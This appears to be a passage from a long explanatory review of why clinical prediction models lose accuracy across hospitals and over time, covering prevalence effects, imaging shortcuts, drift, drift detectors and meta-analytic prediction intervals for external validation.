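positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease.

The model's predicted risks are wrong in the second clinic for the same reason. The odds that a patient is ill are 1 to 9 in the first clinic and 1 to 49 in the second. If the disease looks the same in both places, each patient's odds in the second clinic are 9/49 of those for a patient with the same symptoms in the first. A patient in the second clinic with a predicted risk of 50% then has a real risk of about 16%. Correcting the predictions multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of the patients or the AUROC.

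Van Amsterdam notes that systematic reviews of diagnostic models have found that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence. One likely reason is that hospitals with more cases of a disease often see more advanced cases, which are easier to detect.

The evidence for the theory as a whole is limited. Van Amsterdam compared 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models with the models' original results. Changes in AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts, with about eight times the variance. But only 16 of the validations covered diagnostic models, and the data did not include calibration, so half of the theory went untested.

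Many models also use both causes and effects of the condition they predict. A sepsis model may use a patient's age and cancer diagnosis, which raise the risk of sepsis, together with fever and blood pressure, which sepsis alters. Such a model's calibration and discrimination may both change when the mix of patients changes.

### When the same inputs mean a different risk

Patients with the same recorded inputs can have different risks because the inputs leave something out, such as diet, genes or treatment. A well-known example involving treatment is a pneumonia model from 1997. Its developers wanted to know which patients could safely go home, but they had data only on patients treated in hospital. Patients with asthma were more likely than others to survive, because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model correctly linked asthma to higher survival under that care,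 but using it to send asthma patients home would have been dangerous.

Disease rates can differ widely between populations. Zhang and colleagues built a model on data from 11,564 people to predict the risk of type 2 diabetes within six years from age, body mass index and two blood tests. In that group, there were 9.57 new cases per 1,000 people per year. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, tested the model on 15,464 people in a medical examination programme at a Japanese hospital. They considered the two groups similar, but the rate in the Japanese group was 2.84, less than a third as high.

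The number of cases in Japan was 47% of the number the model predicted, so its predicted risks were on average about twice as high as they should have been. Yet the model's AUROC was at least 0.87 in Japan, compared with 0.77 in the original group. Someone who looked only at the AUROC would have thought the model worked better in Japan.

The model overestimated the number of cases about twofold, while the case rates in the two populations differed more than threefold. If its predictions were right on average in the original group, its four inputs explain part of that difference, and something the model does not measure explains the rest. Part of the error may also come from the published formula, because one of its coefficients did not match the published results and Luijken and colleagues had to choose which to use.

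### Instruments and measurement habits

So far X has stood for facts about the patient, but a model only has what staff and machines recorded. In a heart attack, for example, nobody directly observes the heart muscle dying. The record contains a note about chest pain, a heart trace and a blood test, and each depends on who made it, with what equipment and when. Two hospitals with identical patients can therefore produce different data.

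A change of equipment alone can make a model much less accurate. De Fauw and colleagues built a system that recommends specialist referrals from retinal scans. Its error rate was 5.5% on the type of scanner used in development and 46% on another type. When they retrained only the part that identified layers of tissue in the image, the error rate on the second scanner fell to about 3%, so the part that assessed eye disease had not caused the errors. Conditions in the clinic also matter. Freiesleben and Grote describe a retinal model that matched ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many of the images from clinics in Thailand, where the lighting was poor.

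Smaller differences in measurement also have effects, such as when one clinic weighs its patients and another asks them what they weigh. Luijken and colleagues simulated such differences in datasets of a million people. When the second clinic's measurements were all too high or too low by the same amount, the predicted risks were wrong on average, but the AUROC hardly changed. When its measurements contained more random error, the AUROC fell, and in the worst scenario it was 0.58 instead of 0.74. A model built on imprecise measurements gives them less weight, so imprecision causes problems only when the measurements are more or less precise in the new place.

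### Definitions of the outcome

Hospitals and researchers may also define the outcome differently. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions of sepsis in the same visits. Of these visits, 2.9% met the research definition, which counts patients who have organ failure and whose doctors suspected an infection. Only 2.0% met the surveillance definition, which requires a sustained course of antibiotics, and 1.2% met the Medicare definition, which relies on older criteria for inflammation.

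The choice of definition affects each measure differently. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was highest under the Medicare definition, but at every threshold a larger share of alerts was correct under the research definition, which the hospitals had used to train the model. A hospital that judges alerts by a stricter definition than the developer's will therefore see more false alarms, even if the model works as it did before.

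### Test orders that reveal what doctors suspect

Doctors tend to order more tests for sicker patients. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care and found that those with severe illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients. The fact that a test was done is therefore informative, whatever the result. According to *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (2026), Agniel and colleagues predicted survival from the pattern of laboratory orders without using the test values.

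A model can learn from doctors' decisions about whom to test, even if nobody intended it to. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that orders a lactate test mainly when a doctor suspects sepsis, and records −1 for patients who have not had the test. The lactate field may then predict death even if the measured values add nothing, because −1 means that no doctor was worried enough to order the test.

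If another hospital measures lactate in everyone who comes to the emergency department, hardly anyone there has the −1 that marks a missing value, and the model treats healthy patients as though a doctor suspected sepsis. This failure could happen even if the two hospitals had identical patients. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may carry over to new patients but not to new measurement habits, and recommends that external validation cover both.

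A model can legitimately use clues such as who ordered a scan and why. Radiologists want to know these things too, and the model may predict better with them. But the clues depend on local habits and, like the antibiotic orders that version 1 of the Epic model counted, may reflect only what doctors already suspect. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) therefore recommends also measuring how well a model does before the record shows any sign that staff have recognised the problem.

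### Shortcuts in medical images

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a pattern that goes with the outcome in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. Images contain such patterns too. The best-known medical example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% at both the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. The labels there were also broader, because they included cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

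A neural network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the two places together, but only 0.81 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.73 on those from the NIH. The combined figure could be higher than both because most of the pairs it compares consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUROC of 0.86. A second network correctly identified which of the two places an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but most other parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

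The first network's AUROC was 0.82 in Indiana, down from 0.93 on the pooled data. The drop mainly shows that the shortcut had inflated the pooled result, though people often cite it as proof that the shortcut made the network fail. The network's AUROC in Indiana was about as good as at Mount Sinai, and better than that of networks trained on either source alone and tested in Indiana.

A further experiment by Zech and colleagues is better evidence of harm. They first trained a network on X-rays selected so that 5% of those from Mount Sinai and 5% of those from the NIH showed pneumonia. Its AUROC was 0.74 on pooled test data from the two sources and 0.73 on data from Indiana. They then kept the total number of cases the same but set the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH. The pooled AUROC rose to 0.90, while the Indiana AUROC fell to 0.64. The Indiana data contained only 39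 cases of pneumonia, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

### Do imaging models still use such shortcuts?

More recent studies suggest that models do rely on clues specific to the source of their training data. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) scrambled X-rays, CT scans, heart traces, lung sounds and written discharge summaries until no expert could read them. Models trained on the scrambled data still had an average AUROC of 0.73. Some of that performance could have come from real medical information, since fluid in the lungs makes an X-ray whiter even when the pixels are scrambled. But on scrambled data from other sources the average was 0.52, close to chance, so most of the clues must have been local. For models trained on the normal data, the average fell from 0.87 to 0.68 on data from other sources.

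However, a shortcut does not always make a system perform much worse at another hospital. One network trained on X-rays from Stanford had an AUROC of 0.79 there and 0.77 on another institution's X-rays, even though a version trained on scrambled images had an AUROC of 0.57, above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Chest X-ray models may also infer a patient's medical history from the image. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, estimated each patient's risk from notes written before the X-ray. They then compared patients who had a collapsed lung with patients who did not but whose notes implied the same risk. In this comparison, the AUROC of an X-ray model fell from 0.88 to 0.72. The model may have relied on signs of the patient's history, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the X-rays of high-risk patients without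 a collapsed lung may just be harder to tell apart from the X-rays of patients with one.

Many newer systems build on foundation models, large networks that developers train on huge collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten that analyse tissue samples and found that all ten strongly encoded the medical centre a sample came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reported 93–99% accuracy in predicting the centre from all but one of them, and a later study of 20 models found none that was fully robust. There has been some progress. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found twelve such models consistently more robust than older networks.

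*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model may not use the hospital's identity in its diagnoses, even if the hospital can be identified from the model's internal features. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the scanning site can be detected in the features of brain-scan networks that have not yet been trained on any scans. The tissue study has more direct evidence that this information affects diagnoses, because it examined the mistakes. When a system got the type of cancer wrong, the cause was often the sample's similarity to samples of another type from the same centre.

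### How much of this could developers prevent?

Some failures result from avoidable errors. A model may fit chance patterns in its training data, which is called overfitting, or the data may reveal the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose developers use the records of sepsis patients only up to the onset of sepsis, but use the whole stay for everyone else. The model can then learn that preparations for going home mean no sepsis. It will score well in testing but be of little use on a ward, because nobody there yet knows how a patient's stay will end.

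Other differences are inherent in medicine. Populations differ in what makes people ill, and hospitals differ in whom they test, why they test them and which machines they use. Nobody has measured how much these differences contribute to a system's failure in another hospital, compared with avoidable errors.

Developers can try to remove all site-specific information from a model, but almost every entry in a medical record depends partly on local practice, so they risk removing useful information too. At Mount Sinai, for instance, a network that recognises portable X-rays is detecting a particular kind of machine, but the use of that machine also indicates that the patient was probably too ill to leave the ward.

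## Why does a system that was reliable stop being so, and how is this noticed?

The differences that make a model fail in a new hospital can also develop within one hospital, as its patients, treatments and equipment change. Researchers call this drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that every model has an expiry date, though usually nobody states it. Even a hospital that tested a model on its own patients cannot rely on the result indefinitely.

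### Changes in disease and treatment

Drift can be slow. Davis and colleagues built several models to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury during a hospital stay, using records of 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 throughout, so a hospital that checked only this measure would have missed the growing overestimation.

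Better treatment had a larger effect on EuroSCORE, which predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, as surgeons operated on older patients and on more patients who had recently had a heart attack. But actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, probably because surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. The model predicted 1.4 deaths for every actual death at the start of the period and 2.7 at the end. Its AUROC again showed no steady decline.

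The AUROC can even rise while predictions become less useful. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the 2016 and 2017 data used to build it, and averaged 0.875 from 2018 to 2023. Over the same periods, its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 is unrealistically low because it comes from the training data, but most of the later deterioration happened between 2020 and 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

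The pandemic is also the usual explanation for drift in the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs calculates for more than 5 million people a year. The score ranks veterans by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days, and several of the department's offices treat the top tenth as high risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020. The positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over that period, but did not change significantly before the December 2019 scores.

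In both the first year and the last, the model marked as high risk about 48% of the veterans who went into hospital or died, so the fall in positive predictive value does not mean that it had become worse at identifying high-risk veterans. The share of all veterans with these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, but the score is a ranking and always marks about 10% of veterans as high risk, however many fall ill. Identifying the same share of fewer cases is enough to bring the positive predictive value down to about 14%.

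The pandemic may not be the main cause either. The positive predictive value had already fallen to 15.7% for scores from December 2019, and the 90-day period following those scores ended in March 2020, when COVID-19 had only begun to disrupt American hospitals.

Whatever its cause, the decline made the department's count of high-risk veterans receiving palliative care a poorer guide to the care of the very ill. Among the veterans counted, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69% in two years.

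### Changes in tests, records and scanners

*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists new laboratory hardware among the causes of drift, but new hardware does not always cause it. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart muscle damage, and the researchers found no resulting shift in the data.

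Shifts did appear at another hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, BNP (used to diagnose heart failure) and D-dimer (used to rule out blood clots). Among patients with respiratory diseases, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12. The change in doctors' habits therefore reduced the model's performance more than a new version of a test did.

New record software or coding rules could have a similar effect without any change in care. Suppose a model was trained on records in which −1 in the lactate field means nobody ordered the test. If a new record system leaves the field blank or enters a zero instead, the model receives a different input for the same patient.

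Image models can become unreliable when the machines that make the images change. In one Scottish breast screening service, four mammography machines received a software upgrade at different times. At a fixed threshold, a commercial AI program would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women a month for further tests before the upgrade, and between 24% and 39% after it. The program itself had not changed. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in much the same range, which suggests that the women being screened had not changed much either.

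Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found similar problems with Google's program. On mammograms from 2015 and 2016, it recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. The researchers later ran it silently at two London screening services in 2023, using a threshold based on 2016 data. It recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new data, so it ranked the women as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited them or their images.

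### Changes to the model itself

A hospital may also be using a different model from the one it tested, because suppliers update their products. The update may be an improvement, but the hospital cannot tell that from its test of the old version.

PERFORMS, the quality assurance scheme for British breast screening, gives human readers sets of difficult mammograms with known diagnoses. Researchers used 600 of these cases to compare two successive versions of a commercial program, Lunit Insight MMG. According to *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, the AUROC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Specificity was 87.4% for the old version and 88.2% for the new one.

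Other updates have changed the scores more. An older version of another breast-screening program gave its highest score, 10, to 87.1% of 737 cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. A service that recalls every woman with a score of 10 would catch more of these cancers after the update, but it would also need to know whether more healthy women now receive that score.

If a model is retested on the same cases and its scores change, the change must come from the model rather than the patients. But a fixed set of old images could not have revealed the effect of the Scottish software upgrade, because the upgrade altered only new images.

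Regularly submitting the same set of past cases with known answers is a particularly useful check for hosted language models, which run on the supplier's computers. The supplier can change such a model overnight without the hospital installing anything, and perhaps without changing the model's name. Since a language model may give different answers to the same question, the hospital should first submit the set several times to learn how much the answers normally vary.

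### When a system prevents what it predicts

A model's success can also change the data. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan use the term performativity for a distribution shift caused by putting a model into use. The problem is acute in medicine because doctors use predictions to prevent the outcomes the model predicts.

Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients as high risk and correctly gives each a 40% risk of a complication. The other 900 each have a 2% risk. If nobody acts on the alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others develop the complication. Now suppose doctors treat all the flagged patients and the treatment prevents half of their complications.

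| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors treat the flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Complications among the other 900 | 18 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Every measure is worse in the second column, although the model is the same and 20 patients have avoided a complication. The alerts for those 20 were correct but now count as false alarms, and if the treatment prevented every complication, all 100 alerts would look false.

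The hospital's records cannot show which 20 patients the treatment saved. The figures would be the same if the flagged patients had a 20% risk all along and the treatment did nothing. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment. A hospital could find out by withholding the alerts for a random selection of patients, but if the alerts work, the patients without them are worse off.

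Existing figures sometimes allow a rough check. In January 2019 the veterans' department began using the version of the risk score that Kolla and colleagues studied, and by the following winter hospital stays and deaths had become rarer. If care prompted by the score had caused this, the decline should have been steepest among veterans marked as high risk. The researchers did not examine this, but their figures imply that a hospital stay or death was about 15% less common among high-risk veterans scored in December 2019 than among those scored in December 2018, and about 24% less common among everyone else. Successful prevention is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

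Acting on predictions can also make a model look better than it is. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die, and the predictions will seem accurate.

### Waiting for outcomes

Hospitals can adjust or retrain a model that has drifted, but they first have to notice the drift. The most direct way is to keep comparing predictions with what happens to patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes this as better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring, because it requires known outcomes.

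A decline in reliability can take a long time to notice. For their main analysis, Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to include cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one. Google's program had caught 54% of all the cancers found in that time, and 91% of those found at the original screening. A service that can't wait three years may count only the cancers found at the original screening, but that leaves out the ones the screening missed.

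The hospital also needs enough patients who have the outcome. A common rule of thumb, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, is at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller of the two groups, those with the outcome and those without. The *BMJ* guide *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows what can happen with fewer. It reports 100 simulated tests of a COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. The predicted risks were correct by design, yet the calibration curves varied so widely that many hospitals would have wrongly concluded that the model was badly calibrated.

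Some measures need even more data. The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough, with 1 as the ideal value. *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* gives a calculated minimum of 400 people with the outcome, out of about 8,000, to estimate the slope of its fainting model to within about 0.1 either way.

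The number of cases needed to detect a decline depends heavily on its size. Suppose a model used to catch a share p₀ of cases and now catches p₁. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of new cases required is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 137 cases to detect, and a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 530. A hospital with 400 sepsis cases a year would need four months to detect the larger fall and 16 months to detect the smaller one. A breast screening service that finds eight cancers per 1,000 women would have to screen about 17,000 women to detect the larger fall and 66,000 to detect the smaller one.

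Real tests often fall short of these numbers. The silent run of Google's program in London covered 9,266 women but only 73 cancers. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) covered 22,673 mammograms from three devices in Switzerland, which included 130 cancers, an average of about 43 per device. Some researchers would like repeated local tests to replace external validation, but a small hospital may take years to collect enough cases for each test.

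### Monitoring inputs and outputs

Outcomes take time to arrive, so hospitals can also monitor the model's inputs, such as patients' ages and test results, or its outputs, such as the share of patients it flags. In London, Kelly and colleagues noticed the excessive recalls after about two weeks, long before they could have measured a change in sensitivity. Comparing the program's recall rate with that of human readers helped, since a rise in cancer would have increased both.

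A change in inputs is harder to interpret. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system near Toronto. A detector that combined the images with the model's outputs raised an alarm, after some delay, when COVID-19 arrived, but the model's AUROC, averaged over 14 conditions, barely changed.

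A model's measured performance can stay the same when the data change, because the model may ignore the feature that has changed or may already handle the new kind of patient well. An average can also hide a decline. Kore and colleagues found that figures for individual conditions were more sensitive to drift than the overall AUROC.

Changed inputs can be a misleading explanation for a model's decline, as the veterans' score shows. Kolla and colleagues found marked changes in 19 inputs, including telehealth use and office visits. But when they retrained the model without the inputs they suspected, its performance declined just as much.

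Predictions can also become wrong while the inputs look normal. If a new treatment halves the risk of death from a disease, patients may arrive with the same ages, symptoms and blood results as before. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a similar case by gradually weakening the link between one input and the outcome in survey data. The input monitors raised only occasional alarms, and did so no more often when the change was larger.

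### How often do drift detectors get it wrong?

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested detectors on public chest X-rays originally from a US National Institutes of Health hospital. They altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or brightening them, and ran them through two existing neural networks. One detector monitored the networks' internal features, the numbers a network calculates from an image before making its prediction. The other monitored the outputs. Each test compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images.

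The feature detector missed 3% of the alterations and the output detector missed 48%. Both detectors raised false alarms in 3–7% of tests on unaltered images, so a hospital that tested daily would get one or two false alarms a month. These rates may not hold in practice, because the alterations were artificial and the two networks were mediocre, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71.

The feature detector's low miss rate is also less impressive than it seems, because an alteration may do no harm. In 22 of the 60 combinations of network and alteration, a standard measure of calibration error fell. Badea and colleagues also shifted the internal features in directions that have no effect on a network's predictions. The predictions remained practically identical, but the feature detector raised an alarm all six times, while the output detector never did.

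The experiment also included six shifts that did change the predictions. The feature detector flagged five of these and the output detector flagged three. But in a repeat with two other networks, the feature detector missed all six such shifts, while the output detector caught the four largest, which had made the predicted risks less accurate. A hospital that uses only one of these detectors may therefore investigate harmless changes or overlook harmful ones.

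False alarms also depend on how much data the hospital has. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated a month of monitoring with census records that did not drift. A widely used measure, the population stability index, raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 records a day and on 29 days when there were 100. With 200 records a day, it did so on fewer than two days on average. Another method almost never gave a false alarm, but it also detected almost none of the real changes that Singh introduced. Small samples can also hide real changes. With 500 X-rays, Kore and colleagues' detector missed even large increases in the share of male patients, and a small clinic might take months to collect the 4,000 X-rays the detector needed.

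Drift detectors seem to work better when they are set up for a particular hospital. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) tested ways of monitoring a prediction tool for simulated drift at four centres. Comparing each centre's new data with its own earlier data worked best, with an F1 score of 0.774 (a combined measure of missed drift and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). The next best method scored 0.743.

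Choosing the alarm threshold is still difficult. *KAISEN* (2026) reports 48 simulated runs in which researchers introduced drift into the data of clinical risk models. At one threshold, the monitor missed the drift in eight runs and raised 27 false alarms. The runs were in three groups of 16, each with different random draws. All the false alarms came from one group and seven of the eight misses from another, so a hospital that had tried the monitor on a single group could have badly misjudged it. The researchers recommend no default threshold and instead advise choosing one with drift-free data from the population on which the model is used. They also advise choosing again whenever that population changes, though a hospital may need the monitor to detect the change.

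## What does external validation show about places not yet tested?

A hospital choosing a model usually has no results from its own patients, only results from other places. A good result in Chicago shows that the model worked there, but a hospital in Rotterdam still needs to know how much that result should change what it expects from the model. Medical researchers have nonetheless traditionally treated success on outside data as the test of whether a model works generally, and some journals will not publish a new model without it.

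### Can a model ever be "validated"?

Van Calster and colleagues think nobody should call a prediction model validated, and they give three reasons.

Patients differ between hospitals, even when the hospitals apply the same entry criteria. In a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer, 17 centres in seven countries recruited patients with an ovarian tumour. The mean age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10% elsewhere, and every model had a higher AUROC at the cancer centres.

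The second reason is that staff measure and record things differently. Doctors use the Wells score to estimate the chance of a blood clot in the lung. For one item, they judge whether other diagnoses are less likely than a clot, and they often disagree. In another study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from almost none to about 20%, depending on the clinician. Clinicians with high figures had asked about it more thoroughly, and clinicians also disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

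Third, patients and measurements change over time. A test of EuroSCORE in 2001, for example, would have been a poor guide to its errors in 2011.

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that a single external validation shows only how a model performed in one place at one time. They also see no scientific basis for the usual thresholds for acceptable performance, such as an AUROC above 0.7. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model would have met that threshold at one hospital, where its AUROC was 0.72, but not at another in the same network, where it was 0.54. When journals require an external validation, researchers may be tempted to report only the setting where the model did well.

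Van Calster and colleagues still want more external validation, in more places, followed by a local test before any hospital starts using a model. They add, correctly, that even good results in dozens of varied places would not guarantee success in the next one. Drug trials don't provide that guarantee either, and a hospital can make a sensible decision without it if it knows how much the results have varied.

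### Should local tests replace external validation?

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because the patients resemble those at the hospitals that will use the model. Companies then sell the model across many regions based on a few such tests.

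Many models also use inputs that describe how a hospital delivers care, such as test orders that reveal a doctor's suspicions. Youssef and colleagues call these operational inputs and doubt that a model using them should work everywhere. If a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how.

Youssef and colleagues propose that each hospital first test a model on its own past records, then run it silently and use the results to fine-tune it. The hospital would keep testing the model for as long as it was in use. Software companies already monitor and update their models in this way. Youssef and colleagues see Epic's decision to tune version 2 for each customer as a step toward this approach.

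*All models are local* (2023), a longer version of the argument, gives two reasons to doubt that a hospital with no data of its own can rely on tests from a similar hospital. Nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines.

This is a good reason to run the local test, but a weak reason to give up external validation. Youssef and colleagues also expect too much of local tests. They object that external validation cannot measure a model's usefulness, which depends on what staff do with the predictions. But a silent test can't measure that either, since staff never see the predictions. Youssef and colleagues also write that local validation "ensures reliable local performance", but a test can only measure performance. The hospital protects patients by acting on a bad result, such as by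 changing or rejecting the model.

### What outside tests can find

External validation on existing records can reveal faults before a model affects any patient, and it can also find them in models that doctors already use. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, published in the *BMJ*, describes a test of the Framingham score, which Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended at the time. Collins and Altman, who ran the test, found faults that few doctors could have discovered from their own patients: the score's predicted risks were systematically wrong, and using it at the treatment thresholds then in place brought no net benefit.

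The largest body of evidence comes from intensive care. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict patient deterioration. Only 84 of the studies (15%) included a test on data from a hospital in a different place, although the share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% a few years later.

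On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower in the outside data than in the original data. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in about one in 18. The largest fall was 0.391 and the largest rise 0.140. Rockenschaub and colleagues take such rises as a sign that the two groups of patients differed. Those in the new hospital may have been easier to rank, so a rise doesn't mean that the model improved when it moved.

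The models in the other 488 studies may lose more than this, because researchers who planned an outside test may have taken more care to build a model that would pass it. The AUROC can also hide a serious failure. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, the AUROCs fell only mildly at a new hospital. But when the organisers scored whether warnings came at a useful time, the models did worse there than making no predictions at all.

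The 84 studies also cover far fewer than 84 places. Seventy of them used one or both of two public American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, and 36 used no other data. All the patients in MIMIC come from one hospital in Boston. A team in Germany that tests its model on MIMIC learns whether the model works in a different hospital, but learns little about the German hospitals that might use it. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend choosing outside data to match the intended use, which for a model meant for Germany would be data from a range of German hospitals.

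More recent reviews of intensive care models found somewhat more external validation. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reports it in 27 of 75 sepsis studies, though only three had any prospective evidence. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports it in one third of studies, with the AUROC often falling by 0.05 to 0.1.

External validation also helps hospitals that are too small to test a model properly. Suppose a hospital admits 1,500 patients a year and 4% of them develop sepsis. It sees 60 cases a year, so it would need 20 to 40 months to collect the 100 to 200 cases that the usual rule of thumb requires. By then the model or the patients may have changed.

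Later publications mostly still support external validation but claim less for it. *From bedside to bench* calls it essential for any tool that will be used beyond its first setting, but says it must be repeated as patients and care change. *Developing clinical prediction models* says a model is more likely to work in a new setting if it has worked in many varied ones. With enough results, statisticians can estimate how well the model is likely to perform in a new setting.

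### Forecasting the result at the next hospital

The simplest way to combine results from several hospitals is to assume that the model has the same true AUROC everywhere and that the results differ only by chance. For medical models this is usually false. A random-effects meta-analysis instead assumes that each hospital has its own true AUROC:

result at a hospital = average across hospitals + that hospital's difference from the average + chance error

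The between-site variance, written τ² (tau squared), measures how widely the hospitals' true values are spread. Its square root, τ, is their standard deviation. Testing more patients at each hospital reduces the chance error but doesn't change τ, because τ reflects real differences between hospitals.

Researchers can then calculate two different intervals. A confidence interval shows how precisely they know the average across hospitals. A prediction interval shows where the true value at one new hospital is likely to lie. If m is the estimated average and SE its standard error, the 95% intervals are

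confidence interval = m ± t × SE

prediction interval = m ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here t is a multiplier that is large when there are few hospitals and approaches 1.96 as the number grows.

The nine hospitals that tested version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had AUROCs of 0.54, 0.56, 0.60, 0.66, 0.69, 0.69, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.72. Their unweighted mean is 0.653 and their standard deviation is 0.069. The hospitals had more than 800,000 encounters between them, so chance error is tiny and 0.069 is a fair estimate of τ, the standard deviation of the true AUROC across hospitals. The standard error of the mean is 0.069 ÷ √9, or 0.023, and the 95% t value for nine hospitals is 2.31.

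The confidence interval is therefore 0.653 ± 0.053, or about 0.60 to 0.71. The prediction interval is 0.653 ± 0.168, or about 0.49 to 0.82. At a tenth hospital like these, the model might do no better than chance or might rank patients fairly well. If the hospital wanted an AUROC of at least 0.70, the model would have about a 27% chance of reaching it.

Testing at more hospitals would make the estimate of average performance more precise, but it would not make performance at the next hospital much more predictable. The table shows what the intervals would be if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same.

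| Hospitals tested | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48–0.82 | 0.31–1.00 |
| 9 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.49–0.82 |
| 100 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.52–0.79 |

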